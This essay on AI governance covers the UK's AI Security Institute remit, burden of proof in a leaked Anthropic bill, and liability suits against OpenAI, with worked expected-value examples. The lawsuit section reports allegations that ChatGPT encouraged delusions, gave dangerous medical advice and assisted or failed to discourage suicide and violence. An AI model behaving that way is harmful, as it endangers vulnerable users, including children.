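In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

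The change favoured some present harms over others, so critics who might call it a victory for catastrophic risk over present harm wouldn't be quite right. Fraud and child abuse gained a dedicated team, while bias lost its place. The new remit favours protecting people from criminals and hostile states over protecting them from systems that treat people unfairly while working as their owners intended. Someone wrongly identified by face-recognition software has to turn to other bodies, such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

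There is a reasonable case for the narrower remit, because few organisations can test whether a model helps people build weapons, and a small institute does better work if it specialises. But that case depends on the other bodies having enough money and technical skill to deal with bias, and the renaming did not provide either.

### Who has to prove what

A law also weighs risks when it sets who must prove that a model is dangerous or safe. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that part "not precise enough"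 and promised to rewrite it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described the draft in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

"Imminent" is a demanding word. Suppose officials believe that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction at some point in the next ten years. That is 80 million expected deaths, but a judge might well find that no catastrophe is imminent. By the time one was, people might have copied the model or come to depend on it. Suppose also that blocking the model for a year would cost 1,000 lives that it would otherwise have saved. By expected value, the government should block it if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than

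1,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125

or 0.125 in a million. Hardly any court could assess evidence about so small a chance, let alone call it imminent.

The opposite rule would require developers to prove their models safe. Drug companies already have to give regulators evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so the draft bill would make it harder to stop a model that might kill millions than to keep an untested pill off the market. Clinical trials can measure a pill's side effects, but no trial can show that a model has less than a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, so a strict requirement to prove safety would block every model.

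A court hearing is also valuable because a government could block models to punish companies that had annoyed it. One compromise would be to let officials suspend a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence, but require them to persuade a judge before extending the suspension. The harm from a mistaken suspension would then be small, at about 80 deaths for a four-week delay in the example above.

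### Compensation after the harm

Inspections, safety frameworks and powers to block a model are meant to prevent harm. The law can also make a company pay after harm has happened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

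Most of these alleged harms fall outside both SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the courts may be the only place where the company can be held responsible for them. Lawsuits have some advantages over inspections. Lawyers can examine a particular conversation and its consequences, so no one has to predict what a chatbot will do. The company, which knows its product best, can choose the cheapest way to avoid the next claim. If the company loses, an injured user or a bereaved family may receive compensation.

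Liability prevents harm only if a company expects to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose that a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent ten deaths, and that courts award $10 million for each death. A company that expects to pay for all ten deaths would owe $100 million without the safeguard, so installing it saves $50 million. But if only three of the ten families can prove that the chatbot was responsible, the company expects to pay $30 million and is better off without the safeguard. Such proof is often difficult, as when a man follows a chatbot's advice to rest and dies of a heart attack. For present harms like these, courts can increase damages in successful cases to make up for the cases that fail, or inspectors can require the safeguard without having to show who would have died.

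Human extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no court to hear a claim. The threat of a lawsuit would also fail beforehand, when it is supposed to influence the company, because its managers would know that they could never have to pay. They would still have a reason to be careful, since they would die too, but it is far weaker than the public's. Suppose that a precaution lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, it is worth $800 billion to the 8 billion people alive. To a company with 5,000 employees and major shareholders who count only their own lives, it is worth

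5,000 × $10 million / 100,000 = $500,000

If the precaution cost $1 million, such a company would refuse to pay for something worth 800,000 times as much to everyone.

As a partial remedy, law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the risk the developer imposed on everyone else. Suppose a system kills ten people in a failure that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 80 million. The expected toll of the larger disaster was 8,000 deaths, so at $10 million per death, the developer would owe $80 billion on top of compensation for the ten. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that, and the prospect of paying would give it a strong reason to prevent such failures.

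If the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the damages would be $8 trillion, more than any company could pay. A court would have to estimate that chance with no better evidence than forecasters have. The remedy also depends on a smaller failure happening first, and if the first serious accident killed everyone, only measures taken before it could have helped.
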